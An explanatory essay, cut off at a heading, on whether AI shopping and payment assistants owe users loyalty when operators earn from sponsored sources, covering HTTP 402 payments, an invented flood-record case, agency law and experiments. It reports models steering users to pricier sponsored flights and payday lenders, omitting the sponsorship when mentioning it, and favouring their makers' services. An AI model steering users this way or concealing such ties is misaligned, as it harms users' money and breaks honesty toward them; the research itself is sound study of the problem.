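# Do AI assistants owe users loyalty when they favour paid sources that earn their operators money?

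## How an assistant comes to spend a user's money where its operator profits

A hosted AI assistant runs on a company's servers and answers questions or carries out tasks for its users. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. At first such assistants returned text and people did their own buying, but some assistants can now buy things too. On November 6, 2026, Amazon began letting a small group of invited US customers send text messages to its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which searches for products, compares them and completes the purchase, as Rijo reported in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (2026). Other assistants can pay for things such as one page of an article or a single database lookup, at prices that start at about a cent.

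The company that runs an assistant may profit from what the assistant picks. An investment adviser who secretly took money from a fund for putting a client's savings into it would break a duty of loyalty. It is unsettled whether the company behind an AI assistant owes its users a similar duty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University issue brief, that it should owe them one, especially where the assistant handles health or money. They also note that the US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the subject.

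### The companies behind an assistant, and four legal terms

A purchase of this kind involves several parties. The developer trained the underlying model. The operator runs the assistant for users and can set what it favours, for instance through standing instructions that users never see. Often one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but a travel site that rents a developer's model for its own booking assistant is only an operator. Tool owners supply the outside databases, shops and software that the assistant uses. The user makes the request and, in the cases discussed here, pays.

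Genasci Smith and colleagues make the same distinction between the developer and the "deployer", their word for the operator, and would place duties on both. The distinction matters for tracing where a preference came from, because an operator can write one into the assistant's instructions in an afternoon, while a developer can build one in during training, perhaps without noticing.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Someone who sends a friend to an auction with orders to bid no more than $500 is a principal, and the friend is an agent. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, is a person whom the law requires to put another's interests first within a relationship. A fiduciary's duty of loyalty forbids conflicts of interest, and profits from the role, unless the other person gives informed agreement, which means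 agreeing after being told the facts that matter to the decision. If the friend at the auction quietly took $20 from the seller for keeping the bidding lively, the friend would be disloyal even if the final price was fair.

Genasci Smith and colleagues describe loyalty in AI as acting in users' best interests "within the scope of the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". This is softer than the classical rule in one respect, because a company can disclose a conflict without anyone agreeing to it.

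The technology industry uses "agent" more loosely, for software that carries out a task of several steps with little supervision. "AI agent" is the clearer name for such software. Rijo quotes Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president for conversational shopping, introducing the text-message service as "your personal shopping agent" and adding that it works on the customer's behalf. This marketing label does not by itself make Amazon anybody's agent in law, because legal agency depends on what the parties agreed and who controls whom.

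### How a machine pays

In 1992, the web's designers reserved the status code 402, "Payment Required", for payments by machines. A status code is the three-digit number that a web server sends with every reply, such as 404 for a missing page. According to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the 402 code never caught on because websites came to rely on advertising and subscriptions. AI programs read pages without looking at the advertisements or subscribing, which has revived interest in charging per visit.

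A payment-gated resource is a page, dataset, tool or service that its owner releases only after payment. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*, a guide for programmers from a company that carries traffic for many websites, sets out the basic exchange. With the user's wallet added, it runs like this:

1. The assistant requests the resource, much as a browser requests a web page.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a machine-readable note that states the price and where to send the money.
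3. The assistant passes the note to a wallet, a program that holds the user's spending rules and can authorise payment. If the rules allow the purchase, the wallet produces a proof of payment.
4. The assistant sends its request again, with the proof attached.
5. The server verifies the payment, sometimes through an outside service known as a facilitator, and releases the resource with a receipt.

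Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, illustrate the exchange with an AI agent requesting a weather report. The server quotes 0.01 USDC, about a cent in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the transaction takes seconds. The agent needs no account with the weather service, and no human has to step in.

Two protocols, or shared sets of technical rules, now build on code 402. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402 in May 2025, and it settles payments in digital currencies such as USDC. A year later, a public catalogue for x402 listed more than 13,000 servers, by Li and colleagues' count. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Tempo Labs and the payments company Stripe, also accepts bank cards and lets an assistant pay as it goes during a longer session. According to Cloudflare, an assistant equipped for it can buy from x402 sellers without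 modification. Larger firms have followed. Amazon's cloud business adopted x402 in June 2026, according to BanklessTimes (*Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto*, 2026). In October, Roberts reported on a Mastercard product named Pay for Machines (*AI agents are shopping like never before*, 2026).

A related kind of charge started with crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk for search engines or for training AI models. Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, a website answers a crawler with code 402 and a price, which is one US cent in the example in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*. squirrelscan's *HTTP 402 for crawlers*, the manual for a website-checking tool, warns that a fee meant for a training crawler will also apply to a person's assistant fetching a single page, unless the site owner narrows the rule. With a later product, described in *Announcing the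 Monetization Gateway*, Cloudflare aimed to let sites charge any caller for any resource. In *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, the search consultant Mohanadasan (2026) tried the idea on his own site, and Anthropic's assistant Claude paid. His demonstration page takes test currency, so it shows that the mechanism works but provides little evidence of demand.

Users control an assistant's spending mostly through the wallet. Canton (2026), in *Who told the agent it could spend?*, explains that the wallet checks the amount, the recipient and the user's spending policy before it authorises a payment, and that an application could also ask a person to approve each one. In her example, an assistant has to pay an invoice. The tool that pays invoices charges a separate fee, so one errand can involve payments to two businesses, and an operator could have an interest in either.

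These checks test the price after the assistant has already chosen which server to ask. A $10 limit blocks a $12 purchase but allows a $5 purchase of something available free elsewhere. In Li and colleagues' formal description of x402, the price note lists the resource, the amount, the currency and its network, the recipient and an expiry time, with room for other data. It has no dedicated field to tell the user about a third party who earns something from the sale. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly complain that the protocols connecting assistants to tools settle how the connection works but create no obligation of loyalty to the user.

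### How the operator can gain

An operator tie is any arrangement by which the operator gains when the assistant picks a particular resource. The plainest form is ownership. Amazon's own products compete with other sellers' goods in its store, and Amazon also runs Alexa for Shopping, the assistant that recommends what to buy there. Amazon says more than 400 million people used the assistant within a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). By blocking Muse, a rival company's AI agent, Amazon has also influenced which assistants may shop in its store. Since May 2026, Alexa for Shopping has included the abilities of Buy for Me, an earlier feature that buys goods from competing websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. The assistant can therefore choose between Amazon and its competitors, and Genasci Smith and colleagues found that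 Amazon does not tell users how it weighs the two.

Advertising is the financial tie with the fullest public record. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that annualized revenue from the advertisements had reached $1 billion by the end of August. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Amazon also sells advertising inside its assistants. Its advertising arm, Amazon Ads, tells sellers that their existing sponsored campaigns are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping. On the Echo Show, a household device with a screen, customers who ask Alexa+ for a recommendation receive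 "a mix of organic and sponsored options". Rijo reports that Amazon has not said whether advertisements will appear in the new text-message conversations, and points out that a text has room for only a few products.

Both companies are also moving ads closer to the sale. OpenAI has begun testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT start a conversation with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Amazon has a format for Alexa+ that lets a customer see an ad and complete a purchase in one conversation.

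A commission, which pays the operator for each sale, is the tie most like those of human brokers. There is less evidence about commissions. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an AI agent may favour products that earn the operator a commission and cost the consumer more, but they describe this as a possible harm and name no company that does it.

Content licences are harder to classify because the operator pays the source instead of being paid by it. The nearest current example is a Google pilot that pays publishers a monthly amount for their contribution to its AI. Mohanadasan objects that the amount isn't based on any calculation. An operator that has paid a flat fee for one publisher's articles spends nothing extra when it uses them again and may spend more if it uses another source, so favouring that publisher may save it money. No public evidence shows that Google's pilot affects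 which sources its assistants choose.

An operator with a stake in a payment service would profit from fees on purchases its assistant routed through that service, whichever seller the user bought from. Amazon could make such an arrangement, since one part of the company supports x402 and another runs a shopping assistant. This is an inference from Amazon's structure, and no evidence shows that the assistant earns Amazon fees this way.

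These ties give operators a motive to steer users, but they are not themselves steering. An assistant steers when it moves a user towards an option for a reason other than how well that option serves the request, whether or not anyone intended it. Company announcements are good evidence of that motive but poor evidence of how an assistant behaves, which researchers have to measure by experiment. Genasci Smith and colleagues make this distinction when they write that Amazon has an incentive to "potentially steer" recommendations towards its advertising partners.

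OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that each advertisement is labelled and kept separate from the answer. The company also says, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), that the system that selects advertisements runs separately from the one that writes replies. Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, it covers only an assistant that answers and leaves the decision to the user. An assistant that buys has no obvious place to put the label. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) write in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that shoppers who search Amazon themselves can see which listings are sponsored and scroll past them, whereas shoppers who send an AI agent get back a short list and a sentence of explanation, and cannot see what the agent dropped or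 tell whether a seller paid for its place.

### The flood-record case

The legal arguments are easier to test on a small example with every fact in view. The following one, the flood-record case, is invented.

A user thinking of buying a house asks a hosted assistant to find out whether the house has ever flooded, and lets the assistant spend up to $10. Three sources would answer the question equally well.

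| Source | Price to the user | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Free | Nothing |
| Independent database | $2 | Nothing |
| Partner database | $5 | $1 |

The operator has instructed the assistant to favour its partner and has not told the user about the instruction or the $1. The assistant requests the record from the partner's server, which responds with code 402 and a price of $5. The wallet compares $5 with the limit of $10 and authorises the payment. The server releases the record, and the user learns, correctly, whether the house has flooded. Later the partner pays the operator its $1 under a contract between the two companies, and that payment does not appear in the exchange between assistant and server.

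The user spent $5 on something that was free, but got a true answer within budget and may never find a reason to complain. The partner keeps $4 of that and the operator gets $1. Few people would sue over $5, but a million such requests would cost users $5 million and bring the operator $1 million.

Four variants each change one feature of the case and leave the rest alone.

- **Variant A.** Only the partner's database answers the question fully. The public record and the independent database have gaps. The operator still has its instruction and its $1, but a careful assistant with no tie would have bought the same record.
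- **Variant B.** The operator mentions the tie in its terms of service and nowhere else. The user accepted those terms on signing up, perhaps months before asking about the house.
- **Variant C.** Before any payment, the assistant shows the user all three sources with their prices, and states that the operator earns $1 if the user picks the partner. The user then chooses. The approval step that Canton describes would allow this, provided that someone designed the screen to show the alternatives as well as the price.
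- **Variant D.** Nobody told the assistant to favour the partner. The preference arose in training, and the operator collects its $1 all the same.

Variant D could result from ordinary training. The developer may have trained the model on material that mentioned the partner often and favourably, or rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly when the partner's server was the fastest. If the developer and operator are different companies, the developer earns nothing from the preference it shaped, and the operator that earns the $1 may not know the preference exists.

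## What experiments and audits have found about steering

An assistant might favour the partner's database in the flood-record case for three reasons. The operator may have told it to, as in the basic version of the case. The underlying model may have acquired the preference in training, as in Variant D. Or the owner of a tool that the assistant consults, such as a property-search service, may have put a paid link to the database among its results. The operator can stop the first by deleting the instruction, the developer can stop the second by retraining the model, and the tool owner can stop the third by removing the link. Researchers have mostly studied the three causes separately, and the evidence is strongest for operator instructions.

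### Instructions from the operator

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. In standing instructions, the researchers told each model that the booking site had deals with a few airlines and suggested, but did not require, that it favour their flights. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheaper flight and one from a sponsoring airline at nearly twice the price. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in every trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

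Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates matter less than the spread between them. Two operators with the same instruction could steer their users to very different degrees if they use different models.

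In another experiment, the user asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when the models raised the alternative, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus was one of the models least likely to recommend the sponsor, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it omitted the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

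The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the experiment only shows models following instructions and is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers anyone. The objection is correct about those products, but it also implies that an operator needs only a sentence or two of instructions to make a model steer users. Following instructions also doesn't fully explain the results, because when the researchers told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, it often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

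The blog also objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one. Wealthier travellers might reasonably pay more, and the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off, against 48.6% for poorer users. The objection is fair when applied to that gap. It also raises a problem with the headline rates, which come from trials with the sponsorship instruction in place and so do not show how often a model would have picked the more expensive flight without it.

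In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiments on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models from the original set. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while another with a comparable schedule cost $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The researchers then repeated the test with one short request added to the user's message.

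| What the user added | Sponsored choice, ten open models | Sponsored choice, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

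Asking the models to disregard the sponsorship instruction is close to running the trial without it, although the request may also push them away from sponsors. The rate of sponsored choices under this request was 3.7%, which suggests that the models had little tendency to choose expensive flights otherwise and that the instruction accounted for most of the sponsored choices.

The request in the last row gave the paper its title, but the table it asks for may explain only part of the effect. The request also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule without a table already brought the rate down to 2.4%. In the flood-record case, the user set a limit of $10 but never asked for the cheapest source. Maier and colleagues' results suggest that a user who thought to ask for it would counteract much of the operator's instruction. Telling GPT-4o in the operator's standing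 instructions to serve the customer alone had less effect, lowering its rate only from 45% to 26%.

The size of the operator's reward had little effect. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. If other models behave the same way, the flood-record assistant would favour the partner about as often for a ten-cent payment as for $1.

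The most troubling result concerns payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Wu and colleagues had a user in financial trouble ask for advice, and instructed the models to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Every model they tried recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in 1% or fewer. When Maier and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the ten open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 replies and the two OpenAI models did so in 200 of 200. They counted these replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which also catches warnings against such loans. After reading 30 replies by hand, they estimate that this inflates the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that figure, but the rate would still be very high if the error were much larger.

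Their work also shows that such percentages depend heavily on how replies are scored. A language model read each reply and judged which flight it recommended, and the same 1,000 replies scored 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the model used. An early version of their program put the rate at 4.7% because the judge ran out of room before giving a verdict. Asking for a table had an effect whichever model was the judge, so the difference between conditions is much better established than any single rate.

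An operator may also influence choices by telling an assistant whom it works for. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments and reports that AI agents are usually less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". It reports that Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) found this effect was weaker when the standing instructions said the assistant worked for a booking platform.

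### Preferences learned in training

Counting which shops an assistant picks says little about its preferences, because one shop may stock better goods or appear higher in the results. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, designed a way round both problems. They had 12 models search the web in response to 4,822 requests for products, hotel rooms and academic papers, and then compared matched pairs of results:

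1. A separate model read each result, with web addresses and source names removed, and recorded which of the user's requirements it met. It agreed with human reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another.
2. The researchers paired results from different sources that met exactly the same requirements.
3. They showed each list of results to the model again in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position. This let them compare the two items of a pair at the same place in the list.
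4. They recorded whether the model picked only the first item, only the second, or treated them alike, and combined these outcomes into a score for each source.

The scoring works like a chess rating, which accounts for the strength of a player's opponents. Each source has a rating, β, which is 0 for an average source. When two sources are compared, the chances of a win for the first, a win for the second and a tie are in the ratio e^β₁ : e^β₂ : ν·e^((β₁+β₂)/2), where ν sets how common ties are. A source's preference score is its chance of winning against an average source minus its chance of losing. A score of +10 means the model would select the source's items 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average source.

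All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in each of the three domains, and their preferences largely matched. All of them favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. For the four most common sources in each domain, the median score was +15 among those a model preferred and −18 among those it avoided.

The researchers next paired items where one met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted only comparisons in which the model selected exactly one of the two. When the less suitable item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the model chose the less suitable item 68% of the time at the median. With the sources reversed it did so 2% of the time, and with two neutral sources 19%. These differences show that a model's preference between sources can lead it to choose an item that meets fewer requirements.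 The 68% figure applies only to such pairs and does not measure how often assistants choose the worse item overall.

An unmeasured difference in quality could explain these figures, so Song and colleagues also swapped the source names while keeping the titles and descriptions fixed. In shopping, a preferred name alone raised how often the same item was chosen by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. For hotels, the increase was about 3 to 24 points.

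The same researchers showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models on pairs of answers about products from invented shops, with names such as Kelto and Varnis. The answer marked as better always chose the more suitable product, so the models were rewarded only for picking good products. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. When the names were evenly balanced in training, they chose it about half the time. A developer could produce Variant D in the same way, by training on examples in which the partner's records happened to be the better ones.

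A source's name matters more when other information is missing. When a product's description lacked a price, models sometimes assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap, and giving both products the same price reduced the preference in all five models tested. The effect may be especially strong for payment-gated resources, though this is an inference from the results, since Song and colleagues did not test such resources. A server can publish the price of a flood record, but the assistant cannot read the record until it has paid, so it may have to choose based on the database's reputation.

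Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar preferences in another set of 12 models. When they attached different publishers' names to equivalent articles, the models' choices followed the names, most strongly in the larger models. In real coverage of 3,855 news events, swapping the publishers' names between articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. Telling the models not to be biased did little, and sometimes made the preference stronger. Giving them a specific criterion worked better. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer among Amazon sellers 70% of the time when told to look for a low price, up from 48.4%. Maier and colleagues' rule about the cheapest flight probably worked for the same reason, because it gives the model something definite to compare.

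The model preference most relevant to operator ties is one for the developer's own business, because the developer is often also the operator. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match company names with pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, but on only 10% when told it was Google's Gemini. The preference followed the identity the researchers assigned, which makes it hard to attribute to training or instruction alone. An operator that writes "You are ChatGPT" may only want the assistant to give its name correctly, but the sentence can also trigger a learned preference for OpenAI.

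The effect shrank when the models rated job candidates and software, often to less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, though it was usually in the same direction. It is also far from universal across products. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, so an auditor cannot predict from ownership alone whether a model will favour its maker's products.

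Reading the training data would not necessarily help either. Parikh traced the development of three open models and found that their brand recommendations shifted by 11 to 24 points during the stage in which they learn which of two answers is better. Yet the preferred answer named the brand in question only three times in 260,000 training pairs for one family of models. An operator accused of Variant D could search the data honestly, find nothing about its partner, and still be running an assistant that favours that partner.

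### Paid items that tool owners insert

An assistant with no instruction or learned preference to favour paid sources can still receive advertising from the tools it consults. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside software. In a November 2026 census of these tools, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed their tools. They sent test queries to tools that only look things up, and checked the replies and the tools' descriptions for sponsorship and for affiliate links, which pay a commission when someone buys.

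One study found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads collected carried an explicit sponsored label. The study also checked whether each ad named the advertiser, gave the reason for showing it, stated the commercial relationship or was separated from ordinary results. It found that 42.2% of the ads had no label and did none of these things. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the tool owner's site.

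The ads varied with the user's request. Repeating a query returned almost the same ads, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking about the same subject with an intention to buy reduced the overlap by 0.40. Someone who asks a property tool how flood maps work might therefore see different paid links from someone who wants to buy a flood record. Each tool's labelling stayed the same whatever the query.

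The 0.57% is a share of servers and doesn't measure how many people use them. One popular shopping service could handle more requests than thousands of abandoned test servers. The figure is also a minimum, because the researchers used no accounts or passwords and could not inspect the 159,724 servers that required them. At least 54% of the ads they traced came from tool owners acting on their own, and the researchers could not establish who placed most of the rest.

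The census follows the tool's reply only as far as the assistant, so it does not show whether the assistant picked the paid item or passed its label on to the user. Since a label tends to make AI agents less likely to choose an item, a tool owner who earns commission has a reason to omit the label. The commission usually goes to the tool owner, and the company running the assistant may earn nothing from it and not know about it. Because a paid link can steer users even when that company has no financial stake, it is a poor basis for an accusation of disloyalty, though it may be a good basis for one of carelessness.

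### The nearest tests of real products

OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers has had one partial check. Pouryousef and colleagues report that an audit by Lurie and colleagues, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), found the ads below the response and separate from its text. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft says its Copilot assistant also puts ads below the answer. The paper found no public documentation of any live system that auctions space inside the answer. Anyone can see where an ad appears, but to learn whether an advertiser's money changes the answer above it, an auditor would have to compare answers with and without the money.

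Amazon's Buy Box, the program that chooses a default seller when several offer the same product, provides older evidence that an operator's interests can affect which seller shoppers are offered. Khan and colleagues found that it heavily favoured items that Amazon sold or shipped, whereas language models choosing among the same offers gave more weight to price and ratings. An AI assistant might therefore serve shoppers better than the ranking system it replaces, if its operator does not steer it. The comparison does not prove favouritism, since Amazon's own delivery may be more reliable.

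*The Quiet Bundling*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, reports the closest test of whether an AI product favours its operator's services. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, 25 unfinished programs that needed to call an AI model, and let it choose the company. It chose Anthropic more than 80% of the time. The same model without the Claude Code software chose Anthropic 22% of the time. When the task described OpenAI's service as faster and better documented, Claude Code chose Anthropic 88% of the time and the model alone did so 16% of the time. OpenAI's programming assistant chose OpenAI nearly every time, but mostly switched when told that Anthropic's service was better.

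This is an ownership tie, because a program written to use Anthropic's models sends Anthropic business whenever it runs. The cause may still be innocent. Claude Code comes with a list of skills, or packaged instructions for particular jobs, and one of them covers writing programs that use Anthropic's service. The skill's entry in the list only explains when to load it, but in its recorded reasoning the model treated the entry as a reason to choose Anthropic. An operator can apparently steer users through configuration that nobody intended to express a preference.

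Free Systems measured the code that the assistants wrote, not purchases. The software around the model also changes many things at once, so the gap between 80% and 22% does not isolate the effect of Anthropic's financial interest. The other studies provide less direct evidence. Wu's and Maier's teams invented the sponsorship deals, Song's and Khan's teams studied preferences that involved no money, and the census concerned tool owners. None of them observed an assistant in a live product pay for a gated resource from which its operator earned a share.

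### An audit of the flood-record case

An experiment could fill this gap if the operator cooperated or a regulator compelled it to. Suppose auditors prepare 2,000 requests for the flood history of different houses and divide them at random into two groups of 1,000. The operator keeps the instruction to favour the partner and the $1 payment for one group, and removes both for the other. The model, prices, spending limit and shuffled order of the three sources stay the same.

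Auditors should test the assistant customers use. Researchers commonly test a model through its API, the connection programmers use to reach it directly, but the results can differ. Lehr and colleagues found a very strong self-preference in GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website and none through the API until they told the model which model it was. The Claude Code result supports the same conclusion.

The assistant's choice of source is easier to identify here because the wallet's records show which database received the money, whereas Maier and colleagues needed another model to interpret each reply. The 2,000 purchases would cost at most $10,000, if all went to the partner at $5 each, excluding the cost of running the assistant.

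Now suppose that the assistant buys from the partner in 600 trials with the tie and in 500 without it. The calculation is short:

- Difference: 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points.
- Standard error: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.
- Margin at 95% confidence: 1.96 × 2.2 ≈ 4.3 points.

The tie raised the partner's share by between about 5.7 and 14.3 points. If it had no effect, a gap of 10 points or more would turn up by chance less than once in 100,000 such audits. Because requests were assigned to groups at random, the auditors can attribute the difference to the tie. Over a million similar requests, the tie would bring the partner about 100,000 extra sales and the operator an extra $100,000. If all those buyers would otherwise have received the free public record, they would lose a total of $500,000.

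The margin of error covers only random sampling variation. Auditors would learn less from a thousand slightly reworded questions about one house than from a thousand questions about different houses, and a result from October may not hold after the developer updates the model in November. Small effects also take many trials to detect. The auditors would need about 4,800 in each group to narrow the margin to 2 points.

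The assistant still chose the partner 50% of the time in the group without the tie. An assistant choosing at random among three equally good sources would pick the partner a third of the time, and one that cared about price would never pick it. Something else is favouring the partner, perhaps a preference from training. Removing the tie cannot expose that preference because it is present in both groups. The audit would also miss Variant D entirely. The model had no information about the $1, so removing the payment would change nothing, and the audit would show no difference while the operator went on collecting the money. Auditors would have to swap the databases' names to detect a learned preference, as Song and colleagues did with shops, and edit the tool's reply to detect an advertisement inserted there. The audit would also show no difference in Variant A, but that result would be correct,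 because only the partner can answer the question and the assistant would buy from it anyway.

Steering is harder for outsiders to test because they cannot switch off the operator's tie to its partner. They could compare the assistant's choices before and after the operator signed the contract, but the model can change in the meantime. Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 45% for GPT-4o, while the original study implied about 71%, and they suspect that OpenAI had updated the model between the two experiments.

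### What the audit cannot settle about one purchase

Suppose a user who paid the partner $5 complains, and the operator replies that the assistant would have chosen the partner anyway. In the audit, 600 of 1,000 requests led to the partner with the tie, and about 500 would have without it. Receipts don't show which purchases the tie caused. But if the tie never drives a request away from the partner, it caused about 100 of the 600 purchases, so the chance that it caused this one is about 17%.

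Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. On the same assumption, the audit's results would meet that standard only if the tie more than doubled the partner's share, say from 29% to 60%. An operator could therefore take a substantial sum from its users as a group even if no individual user could prove that the tie had cost them anything.

The assumption may be wrong, because an instruction to favour a sponsor might make an assistant more cautious on some requests and lead it to avoid a partner it would otherwise have used. In the extreme case, the tie could have attracted all 500 of the requests that would have gone elsewhere and repelled 400 that would have gone to the partner. The partner would still have received 600 purchases with the tie and 500 without it, but the tie would account for 500 of the 600, or 83%. The audit's totals are compatible with any share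 from 17% to 83%.

Replaying the complaining user's own request would give better evidence. If the operator had kept the exact model version, instructions and search results from that day, auditors could run the request 100 times with the tie and 100 times without it. Suppose the assistant chose the partner 95 times with the tie and 3 times without. At least 92 of those 95 choices would be due to the tie, and the operator's reply would be hard to believe. The assistant's recorded reasoning might also help, as it did with Claude Code, though a model's stated reason is not always the real cause of its choice. The operator holds all of this material, and the user has only a correct flood record and a $5 receipt.

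## Whether the operator is the user's agent in law

If the operator in the flood-record case is the user's agent, it owes a duty of loyalty and its hidden $1 would be hard to defend. American courts usually take their definition of agency from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made rules that has no force of its own but that judges widely follow. Section 1.01 sets three conditions:

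1. The principal and the agent each show that they agree to the arrangement.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that there is no agency if any of these is missing. DeMott adds that an agent must be able to change the principal's legal position towards other people, for instance by committing the principal to a purchase.

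Someone can be an agent for one purpose and not for another. Kleinberger (2011), in the law textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives the example of Mr Jaggers in *Great Expectations*, who is his client's agent for handing money to Pip but not for carrying back Pip's thanks. The question here is whether the operator is the user's agent for choosing where to spend the user's money. In California, the person who asserts an agency has to prove it, according to Justia's *CACI No. 3705. Existence of “Agency” Relationship Disputed*, so a user there would have to prove that the operator was their agent.

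### Why the duty would fall on a company

The assistant itself cannot be the agent, because an agent must be a person, which in law includes a company. The Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", in a passage that the lawyer Zefang Wu quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026). The rule also has a practical reason, which is that a program owns nothing, so a user who won a case against it could collect nothing, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out.

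Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Desai and Riedl (2026) discuss the case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* and warn that treating software as a legal person could let companies escape responsibility for it.

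The user has the assistant find a flood record, and the operator uses it to serve customers and earn $1, so calling it an instrument does not settle whose instrument it is. If it were only the user's, the operator would resemble a hammer maker, who owes buyers a sound hammer but no loyalty and has no say in how they use it. That comparison fits a program that people run themselves better than a hosted assistant, because the operator runs the assistant throughout the errand and has told it which database to prefer.

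Some scholars doubt that agency law can do much about AI agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify familiar problems of delegation, such as an agent who knows more than the principal or who serves someone else, but argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail when software makes very fast decisions that nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl reply that engineers can restrict what software can do through the connections it uses to reach other services, and can train it to avoid conflicts of interest, so they need not discipline it like an employee.

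Both arguments concern control over the software, but in the flood-record case the software did what its operator told it to. Technical limits would help only if the operator wanted them. Penalties look more promising than Kolt's doubts suggest, because a company loses money when it pays damages. Variant D is harder because the preference arose in training and nobody decided to favour the partner. A penalty would work there only by giving the operator a reason to search for preferences it hadn't intended.

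### The case for agency

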